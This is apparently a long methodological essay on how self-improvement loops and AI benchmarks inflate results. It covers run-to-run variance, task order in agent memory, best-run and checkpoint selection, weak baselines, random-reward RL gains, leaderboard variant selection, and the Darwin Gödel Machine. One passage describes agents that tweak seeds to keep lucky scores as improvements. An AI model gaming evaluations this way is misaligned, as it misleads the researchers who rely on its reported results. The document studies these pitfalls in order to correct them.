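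The researchers used three sets of web-browsing tasks: 812 from WebArena, 910 from VisualWebArena, which requires the agent to interpret images, and 267 from SCUBA, which uses customer-management software. These sets cover twelve domains, such as shopping sites and maps. They ran each method three times from start to finish, along with the same agent without memory.

The standard deviation across runs was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons (two methods in each of twelve domains), lower in five and unchanged in two. This fits the idea that the effects of chance accumulate in memory, but standard deviations from three runs are unreliable. Both methods were also compared with the same three runs without memory, so a baseline that happened to vary little would make both look unstable. In SCUBA's administration domain, the baseline runs differed by at most one task in 158, which largely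 explains why the standard deviation rose by 429 per cent with one method and 600 per cent with the other.

Tests with other language models gave weaker evidence that memory increases variation between runs. On WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in seven of 12 comparisons using GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Runs differed widely with every model, whether or not memory increased the differences.

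On WebArena's GitLab domain, which has 180 tasks on a site for hosting software projects, reporting the best run instead of the worst could raise the score by 4.4 points for the agent without memory and 7.8 points for the agent with ReasoningBank. The published average, standard deviation and gap between best and worst runs fit only one set of ReasoningBank results, with 101, 104 and 115 tasks solved. Two sets fit for the agent without memory, either 94, 95 and 102 tasks or 92, 99 and 100.

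| GitLab tasks solved | Lowest run | Middle run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory, if 94, 95 and 102 | 52.2% | 52.8% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Without memory, if 92, 99 and 100 | 51.1% | 55.0% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| With ReasoningBank | 56.1% | 57.8% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

On average, ReasoningBank scored 5.4 points higher than the baseline. A team that compared its best ReasoningBank run with the average baseline would have reported a gain of 10.0 points. With only one run of each, it could have reported anything from almost no difference to a gain of about 12 points, depending on which runs it got.

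Comparing the best run from each side would still have shown a gain of 7.2 or 8.3 points, depending on which set of baseline runs is correct. Choosing the best run favors the method whose runs vary more, so a loop that amplifies chance differences between runs has an advantage in any such comparison, even when every method gets the same number of tries.

Comparing the best run with memory to the best run without it would not have shown a gain in every domain. In the map domain, the average was 48.6 per cent with ReasoningBank and 53.2 per cent without memory. More than one set of individual run results fits the published figures, but in all of them the best run with memory solved no more tasks than the best run without it.

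Over all 812 WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.8 to 56.3 per cent. The 1.5-point gain had a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues do not give the overall score of each run, but if runs varied equally with and without memory, the p-value implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The best of three runs is expected to score 0.85 standard deviations above the average, or about 1.1 points here. A paper that reported only the best ReasoningBank run would therefore typically have claimed a gain of about 2.6 points instead of 1.5.

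A small real gain from memory is still plausible despite the high p-value. When Ye and colleagues doubled the number of runs to six, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value fell to 0.07. At this level of variation, reliably detecting a small gain would take about 14 runs of each agent.

The extra runs also widened some gaps between the best and worst runs. On shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's gap grew from 3.2 to 8.0 points. Some widening is likely, because a larger sample has more chances to include extreme scores. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.5 with six and 3.1 with ten. Comparisons between papers with different numbers of runs should therefore use standard deviations rather than best-worst gaps.

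### The order of the tasks

Repeating a run with new seeds does not vary the choices that all the runs share, such as the order in which an agent with memory attempts its tasks. Earlier experiments usually followed the benchmark's own numbering. Ye and colleagues found that on WebArena this order runs roughly from easy to hard. Without memory, the agent solved about 75 per cent of the early tasks but fewer than 40 per cent of those numbered above 150.

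They then shuffled the tasks in two different ways and ran each method three times per order:

| WebArena tasks solved | Benchmark's order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The agent without memory scored 54.8 per cent, so ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points in the default order became an average loss of about 4.5 points in the shuffled ones. The default order may not have been chosen for its results, since the people who wrote the tasks may simply have started with easy ones. But it gave the memory methods the same advantage in every run, so an error bar based on those runs would not have shown the possibility of a loss in other orders.

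Ye and colleagues suspect that missing information explains part of the loss. The model that wrote the notes didn't know that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending programming interfaces the agent couldn't use. Giving that model the marking criteria, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions raised ReasoningBank's score in the first shuffled order from 49.8 to 52.7 per cent. Across the shuffled orders, this recovered 31 per cent of the lost performance, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

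Shuffling the tasks did not lower scores on every benchmark. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank scored 56.0 and 56.4 per cent in the shuffled orders, compared with 55.6 in the default order and 54.9 without memory. On WebArena, shuffling also lowered ReasoningBank's score with other language models, though by less. It fell from 40.5 to 37.0 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B and from 51.0 to 48.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without memory, the two models scored 40.6 and 49.0.

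A training method can legitimately use an easy-to-hard order if the team discloses it and can arrange it in practice. Someone deploying an agent usually cannot, because users send requests as their needs arise. The average over several random orders is therefore more relevant to deployment, and two shuffles give only a first estimate of it.

### When a team wants the best run

Researchers usually make few runs because of the cost, which is a better reason in some experiments than in others. One pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini cost Ye and colleagues about $25, not counting the small added cost of memory, so the 28 runs needed to settle whether ReasoningBank helps would cost about $700. Nine runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, at about $22,000 each, would cost nearly $200,000, not counting repeat runs of the baseline.

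Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty in *Automating ML for Science*, which introduces AGENT4SCI, a set of 20 scientific benchmarks on which an agent tries to improve the best published machine-learning model. On each benchmark, the agent gets eight high-end graphics processors for 12 hours and cannot see the test data. Running each of four agents once on every benchmark takes 7,680 processor-hours, so running each nine times would take about 69,000.

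Zhong and colleagues also give a principled reason for making few runs. They say that AGENT4SCI is not meant for ranking agents, and that what matters most is whether the best run brings a new insight into the scientific problem. This aim is reasonable when someone can check the insight independently. If an agent finds a better way to train a model of the electricity grid, other people can use it no matter how many attempts failed.

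To see how much results vary, the researchers repeated the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on six benchmarks. The percentages show how far the agent improved the benchmark's metric over the published model:

| Benchmark | Main run | Three repeats | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (changing objects in the sky) | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.5 |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | 6.1 | 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 | 6.1 |
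| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.4 | 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 | 7.5 |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.9 | 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 46.4 | 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 | 45.9 |
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | 64.4 | 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 | 47.9 |

The main run was not the best of the four on any of these benchmarks, so there is no sign that the researchers picked it for its score. The first five results were stable because the agent reached them by ordinary engineering, such as replacing part of the model with a stronger one. On PFDelta, the largest gains depended on a less obvious idea: training the model directly on the physical error that the benchmark measures. The agent found this idea in two of the four runs.

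The results a team would most like to show are thus those that depend on an insight, and a single run is the least reliable guide to them. Four runs give little information about how often the insight would appear again. With two successes in four, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. At the low end, a user would need about 15 runs on average to get one success, and at the high end usually just one.

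The PFDelta result also affects the average over all 20 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest mean improvement, 10.4 per cent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 9.6. Replacing the main PFDelta run with the average of the four PFDelta runs lowers Opus's mean to 9.6, the same as Sonnet's. Sonnet has only one run per benchmark, so its figure is uncertain too. Zhong and colleagues rightly warn against reading the averages as a ranking.

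Their broader claim, that today's agents improve on the published model in all 20 benchmarks, is based on the best of four agents on each benchmark. Opus by itself improved on the published model in 18. The claim is accurate for at least one agent per benchmark, but someone who ran a single agent once should expect less.

Researchers can also filter runs without looking at the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro often failed to save a model that the evaluators could test, and the researchers reran it from the start each time. It succeeded on the first attempt on 13 benchmarks, the second on four, the third on two and the fifth on one, so 20 scores took 32 runs. Zhong and colleagues disclose this and say it probably inflates Gemini's average. The fifth attempt produced the best score of any agent on TIDMAD, a gain of 14.0 per cent.

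An agent may also choose among seeds. Zhong and colleagues observed that once an agent had found something that worked, it often spent the rest of its time adjusting seeds and learning rates. If a loop can edit the seed in its own training code, it can keep a new seed as an improvement, just as it keeps a new algorithm. This is loop selection, and the cost of the run includes it. The gain rarely lasts, because the same seed has different effects after any later change to the code. But the lucky score remains the one to beat, which creates the risk of lock-in described earlier.

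To discourage this, Zhong and colleagues wrote optional instructions that tell the agent not to run the original model with many seeds or tune its settings. The final model must also use the same seeds as the original, and a combination of copies of one design that differ only in their seed is not a valid submission. These rules prevent the simplest forms of seed-picking, but results can still differ between runs of the agent itself.

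### Single results in recent loop papers

Papers on new loops still often give one score per method. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a loop in which one model writes search questions and another learns to answer them, with each model's progress shaping the other's training. For the larger of the two models in the main comparison, the average over seven benchmarks was about 40 per cent, against 37 for the previous method, Dr. Zero. The main results show no spread across runs, and the scores for competing methods come from the original papers. A reader cannot tell from those results whether a second run would preserve the 3-point lead.

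There is some indirect evidence that it would. The researchers applied the loop to five language models, and it beat Dr. Zero with all five on questions that require several pieces of evidence, by 1.7 to 9.5 points. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the loop would win all five about once in 32 times. Success with several models can partly make up for a lack of repeated runs, provided the paper includes every model the team tried. But it does not show how much the result for any one model would change on a second attempt.

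*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) describes RuHarness, which rewrites the code and instructions around a language model while updating its list of the agent's weaknesses. On tasks kept out of the loop, RuHarness averaged 53.7 per cent with one language model, 4.5 points ahead of the best competitor. The main results again give one figure per method and domain.

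Some of these figures rest on very few tasks. All the scores on the held-back software-engineering tasks correspond to whole numbers out of 36, so the lead of 63.9 per cent over 58.3 is a difference of two tasks. A single score near 50 per cent on 36 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points. The case for RuHarness is stronger across all the domains, since it came first or tied for first in five domains with each of two language models. One method would rarely do that in all ten comparisons through chance in a single evaluation. But Chen and colleagues do not show how much the 4.5-point lead would change if they ran the loop again.

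## Choosing settings, baselines and checkpoints

Unlike a new seed, which changes only the luck of a run, a new setting can change how well the method works. Settings include the wording of the prompt, the order of the tasks and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. Every team has to try several settings before a method works properly. The comparison is unfair when a team does this for its own method but hardly at all for the baseline, the older or simpler method it hopes to beat.

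### Fifty trials against two

Suppose a new self-improvement loop and its baseline are equally good, each with the same average score and a standard deviation of 2 points across the settings a sensible team might try. The team that built the loop has worked on it for months and tried 50 combinations of settings, but it downloaded the baseline's code only last week and tried two.

On average, the best of 50 normally distributed scores is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two is 0.56 above it. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the new loop therefore appears 3.4 points better (4.5 minus 1.1). It will score higher about 96 per cent of the time (50 times in 52).

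If the spread comes entirely from noise in the test, both winners will average the same score on fresh tasks. If the settings really differ in quality, the 3.4-point gain will remain on every retest, although the baseline would have done as well if it had also had 50 trials. If noise and real differences contribute equally to the variance, the gain on fresh tasks will be 1.7 points. To find out how much of that gain comes from the new loop, the team has to tune the baseline too.

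Leech and colleagues call the use of weak or poorly tuned baselines "baseline nerfing". By one count they cite, 79 per cent of papers claiming that machine learning beat standard numerical solvers for partial differential equations had used a weak baseline. They ask researchers to tune the new method and the baseline a "similar amount", but concede that this is hard to define. Fifty trials each may be too few for a method with many settings, and a baseline's published settings may already come from a long search. Giving every model the same prompt can also be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model can handicap another.

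### How far settings can move a score

Many self-improvement loops train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and teams often test the models on very small sets of competition questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined how much these scores change when the model stays the same. It tested up to nine models on AIME'24 (30 questions), AMC'23 (40 questions) and MATH-500 (500 questions).

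| What changed | Largest reported variation in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 points on AIME'24, 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature (how often the model picks less probable words) | 15 points |
| Top-p (how many of the less probable words it can pick from) | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |

Chance could explain part of the difference between clusters, but probably not all of it. If each cluster's score was an average over ten seeds, as in most of the paper, the best and worst of the five clusters would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

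The original teams had evaluated their models at temperatures ranging from 0 to 0.7 and averaged from one to 64 attempts per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the models with the same software and hardware, using ten seeds on the small sets and three on the larger ones. They tuned the sampling settings for each model separately. This treats the models equally, but if a team tunes on the same questions it reports results on, every score will be somewhat inflated.

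The table shows results for models that separate teams trained with reinforcement learning, starting from either DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME'25 is the 2025 competition.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B, before further training** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS (average of three versions) | 30.0 | 22.9 | 84.5 |
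| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before further training** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but almost none of that remained on retesting. Among the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues consider only DeepScaleR a robust improvement. They interpret FastCuRL's smaller gain on AIME'25 as overfitting. That may be too harsh, because FastCuRL kept 4.7 of its 7.6 points there, a gain of about 2.3 standard errors if seeds are the only source of random variation.

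LIMR is a clearer case, gaining 10 points on AIME'24 and losing 0.9 on AIME'25. Choosing settings or checkpoints by their AIME'24 scores would produce this pattern, but so would training data that included the older questions. LIMR and Oat-Zero both improve substantially on MATH-500, so reinforcement learning did raise this starting model's measured performance.

Whether Oat-Zero looks like progress depends on the baseline and the benchmark. On MATH-500, it scores 15.1 points above its starting model but 3.5 points below the version that Alibaba trained to follow instructions. On AIME'24, it beats both. A paper could accurately report just one of these comparisons, and its choice would affect how good the method looks.

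Models trained on worked solutions written by stronger models held up better. OpenThinker, for instance, scored 30.5 per cent on AIME'24 and 26.0 on AIME'25, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 for its instruction-tuned baseline.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains from training that contained no information about which answers were right. Normally in this kind of training, a model writes several answers to each question, a program rewards the correct ones, and the training makes rewarded answers more likely. The researchers replaced the program's rewards with less informative ones.

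One alternative rewarded answers that matched the most common of 64 answers the model had given before training. This is a simple form of self-improvement, since the model supplies its own labels. Another rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong answer. A format reward went to any answer with a box around the result, and a random reward was given as if by coin flip.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote raised it by 27.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward run for comparison, a reader would naturally credit the whole 27.1-point gain to the model's own labels. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

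Training appears to have strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, though it could not run it, and those answers were correct much more often than answers without code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose above 90 per cent. Forcing the original model to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points.

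Random rewards can have this effect because of a safeguard in the training algorithm, GRPO. In each update, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fifth, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The safeguard therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to write.

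When the researchers disabled the safeguard, random rewards no longer produced a gain on average. But some runs still reached high accuracy by chance, so a team that reported only its best run could still have claimed an improvement.

### The dispute over the starting score

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with scores for the same models from the developers or from *A Sober Look*. They found that most of the papers had substantially underreported the starting scores. *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported 49.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while *A Sober Look* reported 64.3 per cent.

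| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Difference from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column is not a corrected estimate of the gain, because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models. A better evaluation might raise the scores after training too. Their evidence makes the size of the gains uncertain but does not show that training had no effect.

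Their main argument holds even if training did help. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction can raise a score without changing the model, so a paper that claims new reasoning ability should first show that its trained model beats a well-prompted version of the starting model. They also ask researchers to publish trained models and individual answers, which would let others test both versions under the same conditions.

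*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, confirmed that the starting score depends strongly on the prompt. The untrained model scored 19.4 points higher with meaningless placeholder text as the prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text also outperformed the other prompts the team compared, including the one from *A Sober Look*. The team maintains that its findings about random rewards hold across several prompts.

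The placeholder result makes it hard to define a fair baseline. If a search over prompts can find gains from nonsense prompts, which nobody would expect a competing team to try, a self-improvement loop that rewrites its own prompt can too, so the baseline would need a prompt search of similar size.

### What later work found about random rewards

Later studies support the explanation that GRPO strengthens existing preferences. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. It drifted towards whichever action the starting policy favoured, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise found that under random rewards the safeguard mainly changes how varied the model's choices are, rather than teaching it anything from the rewards.

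Another explanation is that Qwen had seen some of the test questions during its original training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement-learning results to this contamination. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. On AIME'24, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, but on AIME'25, whose questions are newer than the model, the gains from rewards not based on correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suggest instead that the gains were smaller because the newer questions are less like the material the model learned from.

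*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had switched to a better way of solving problems would also show this pattern, so this criterion alone cannot separate the two explanations. Both could also be true, since a memorised answer is one of the things a model may already be inclined to write.

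In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues state that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The ICML 2026 version, *Spurious Rewards*, recommends testing methods on several model families and using uninformative rewards as a control. For a self-improvement loop, this would mean running the same training with shuffled or random scores. Only the gain beyond that control can be attributed to the loop's feedback.

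Even with this control, papers may give trained models a larger evaluation budget than their baselines, as *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out. Training can also turn abstentions into confident answers, which raises accuracy if the benchmark does not penalise wrong guesses.

### One published variant out of many

A developer may also train several versions of a model and release only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to use its leaderboard to choose which version to release. On this website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, which companies use to advertise their models.

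The researchers identified unreleased models in a sample of votes collected from January to March 2025. They counted ten variants from Google and 27 that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they abandoned. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer.

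Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1200. The best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission. A summary box in the paper instead gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers behind the 100-point claim had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. Both figures depend on how much the variants are assumed to differ, so neither measures what Meta or Google gained.

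The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If these margins are 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high.

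Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap may combine luck with a real difference in what voters prefer, but two versions are too few to tell how much each contributed. If developers choose among versions that really differ, some of the advantage from picking the highest scorer should last.

LMArena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The news site The Decoder reported that LMArena also disputed that submitting more variants automatically gives an advantage. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the response missed the main issue, which is that a company can test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

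LMArena's policy prevents a company from attaching one variant's score to another. It also prevents selection inflation if the public score uses only votes cast after release, because that excludes luck from the private test. If earlier votes count too, some of that luck remains in the score, although new votes will gradually dilute it.

Even with fresh votes, someone comparing how well two companies train models would need to know that one had tried 27 variants and the other only one. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants.

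Private testing also collects users' questions. A company can train later models on them and then test again, which makes the leaderboard part of its improvement process. In the researchers' own tests, running three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

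Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts were behind a result. The limit alone would reduce the effect of selection but would not show how much had occurred.

### Which checkpoint to report

Even with one model and fixed settings, a team must decide which checkpoint to report. Shao and colleagues published gains on MATH-500 at two points in training:

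| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |

The first three rewards give almost the same result at either checkpoint, but the ranking of the other two reverses. The format reward leads the random reward by 6.4 points after 150 steps and trails it by 7.6 after 300. Someone who picked the better checkpoint for each would report nearly equal gains of 22.0 and 21.4.

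Accounts of the study therefore give different gains. An earlier version of its main figure, reproduced in Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, shows scores after 150 steps, while the June 2025 preprint uses 300. Co-author Nathan Lambert reported gains of 19.8 points for the format reward and 15.8 for the random one in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The later checkpoint makes the paper's most surprising case look stronger, but it is also a natural place to measure because the training shown in the main plots ends there.

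Picking a checkpoint by its test score can inflate the result even if all the checkpoints are equally good. If a team tests 20 such checkpoints on 500 questions and accuracy is about 70 per cent, each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 3.7 points, too high. On a set as small as AIME'24, where single runs of R1-Distill-1.5B had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, picking the best of 20 would add about 9 points.

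Neighbouring checkpoints usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the 20 checkpoints formed five groups of four, and the checkpoints in each group always made the same errors, the team would in effect be choosing among five candidates. With 2 points of noise, the inflation would be 2.3 points instead of 3.7. If every pair of checkpoints instead had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be about 1.9 points. In practice the correlation usually weakens as checkpoints get further apart, so saving more checkpoints from the same stretch of training adds less inflation than training for longer and saving them at the same interval.

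### When the loop stops

A model trained on its own outputs in a self-improvement loop can also get worse after a good start, for example because it learns from its own mistakes. Suppose a model's true accuracy starts at 50 per cent and is 55, 58, 60, 57 and 53 per cent after each of five rounds. A team that reports the third version can fairly claim to have produced a model with 60 per cent accuracy, but someone who runs all five rounds will end up with a model only 3 points better than the original.

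Stopping after the third round requires some way of knowing that accuracy is about to fall. If the team found the peak using questions with known answers, those answers helped to produce the result. This matters most when a paper claims that its loop needs no human-labelled data, because the team used labels to decide which model to keep, even if it used none in training.

Reporting only the peak also hides evidence about whether gains compound. In this example, the first three rounds suggest steady progress, but the last two show that running more rounds does not keep raising the score. If a team stops after round three because the score is high, readers will not learn what would have happened next.

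A stopping rule avoids this ambiguity if the team writes it down before seeing any test scores. The rule can be as simple as "run five rounds and report the last". It can also use a validation set, for instance by stopping when the validation score has not risen for two rounds and keeping the version that scored highest. The second rule is loop selection, and the resources it uses include the rounds run after the peak and any labels in the validation set.

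Writing the rule down in advance does not keep the test set from influencing the choice if earlier runs on the same test questions suggested the rule. For example, a team may see in a pilot that test accuracy peaks in the third round, specify three rounds for the next run and follow that plan exactly. The team should instead base the number of rounds on validation scores or use new test questions for the final measurement.

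If the team chooses the new loop's best round but takes the baseline's final checkpoint, the loop gets an extra chance of a lucky score and avoids any late decline. Applying the same validation rule to both removes this advantage. Publishing every round's test score, with the round selected by the rule marked, would also show readers whether the loop was still improving when the team stopped it.

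## Choosing the best agent or program that a search produced

Some self-improvement loops keep many versions of an agent and let any of them produce the next one. When the search ends, the researchers present the best agent they found. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang and colleagues report that its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. They describe the search in enough detail for readers to judge how much of this rise could come from picking the best agent.

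### Inside the Darwin Gödel Machine

The search starts with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that stays the same throughout. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The search keeps an archive of every agent that can still edit code, however badly it scores. Each new agent comes about in four steps:

1. The search program draws a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working offspring.
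2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

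1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and c is the number of its working offspring. If neither has offspring, an agent that scored 50 per cent has about ten times the chance of one that scored 20 per cent. Once the better agent has ten working offspring, their chances are about equal.

Luck in the scoring therefore affects the whole search as well as the final choice. If an agent that truly solves 35 per cent of tasks happens to score 45, its chance of becoming a parent doubles. However, every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being a parent, so the search is less likely to get stuck on a lucky agent than a loop that keeps only its current best version.

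The search on SWE-bench produced 80 new agents, and about 41 of them could still edit code. Two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their parents, so a loop that accepted only higher scores would have discarded them. The final agent can view part of a file, replace a single passage without rewriting the rest, and start again if its first attempt changed only test files.

### The rise from 20 to 50 per cent

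Luck alone could not have produced a score of 50 per cent. In the earlier example of a loop that improves nothing, the best of 80 agents reached about 33 per cent on 60 tasks. Here, an agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent would have to solve at least 25 of the 60 tasks to pass the 40 per cent threshold, which would happen about once in 10,000 tries. It would then have to solve 100 of the 200 tasks, when it would be expected to solve 40.

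Selection may still have added a few points to the score. The final 200 tasks include the 60 that decided whether an agent could attempt the rest. If luck raised the winner's score on those 60 by 10 points, it would raise the final score by 3. The other 140 tasks could also have inflated the score if several agents attempted them and the team picked the highest scorer. If five equally good agents reached that stage, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average, or less if their errors were correlated.

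A clean measurement, on tasks the search had not used, would have been fairly cheap. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and the search used only 200 of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that scoring an agent on 60 tasks cost $350, which implies about $1,750 for the remaining 300, or 8 per cent of the cost of the run. The actual cost would have been somewhat higher, because the better agents used more computation per task than the original.

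All 200 tasks come from three software projects, and about three-quarters are from Django. OpenHands, an agent designed by people, solved 51.0 per cent of the 200 tasks and 53.0 per cent of the full 500, so the 200 do not seem unusually easy. But the evolved agent, unlike OpenHands, developed through repeated failures on these particular tasks, so its success rate on other projects might be lower.

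The tasks could also influence the agent more directly, because o1 saw the private tests that determine whether a solution counts as correct when it diagnosed a failure. o1 was told to suggest improvements that would help with any software project, and the agent never saw the tests while it was being scored. The researchers inspected logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. This makes cheating unlikely, but a series of general-looking changes can still suit the tasks that prompted them better than other tasks.

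### How much of the gain came from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with one part removed or changed. They used both SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
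| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The third row is the most useful for working out what produced the gains. In that version, improved agents never edit code, so improvements found during the search can't make later edits better. It still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The proposals, the fixed editor and the selection of good agents were therefore enough to produce more than half of the improvement on each benchmark. Letting improved agents do the editing added at most 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

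The comparison slightly favors the full system. It cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench and the version with a fixed editor about $10,000, so a team could have run the cheaper version twice and kept the better result. If that version's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, this would have added about 1.7 points on average. The full system also had more working agents to choose from (41 against 26), which could add another point or so through luck. Neither advantage comes close to explaining an 11-point lead, but the lead's true size is uncertain because each version was run only once.

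### From 50 Polyglot tasks to the whole benchmark

On Polyglot, the team retested the winner on the full benchmark of 225 tasks, and its score fell from 38.0 per cent on 50 tasks to 30.7 per cent on all 225. The starting agent scored 14.0 and 14.2 per cent respectively. Most of the winner's gain over the starting agent remained, but it shrank from 24.0 to 16.5 points.

The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks. If the winner again solved 19 of these, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6 per cent. On those tasks, its gain over the starting agent was only about 14 points.

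The drop looks like selection inflation, but one case cannot prove it. A score of 38 per cent on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. An agent that had not been selected for its score would still do this much worse on the other 175 tasks about one time in nine, because the 50 happened to suit it. The starting agent's steady score does not rule out chance, since the same tasks may not suit both agents.

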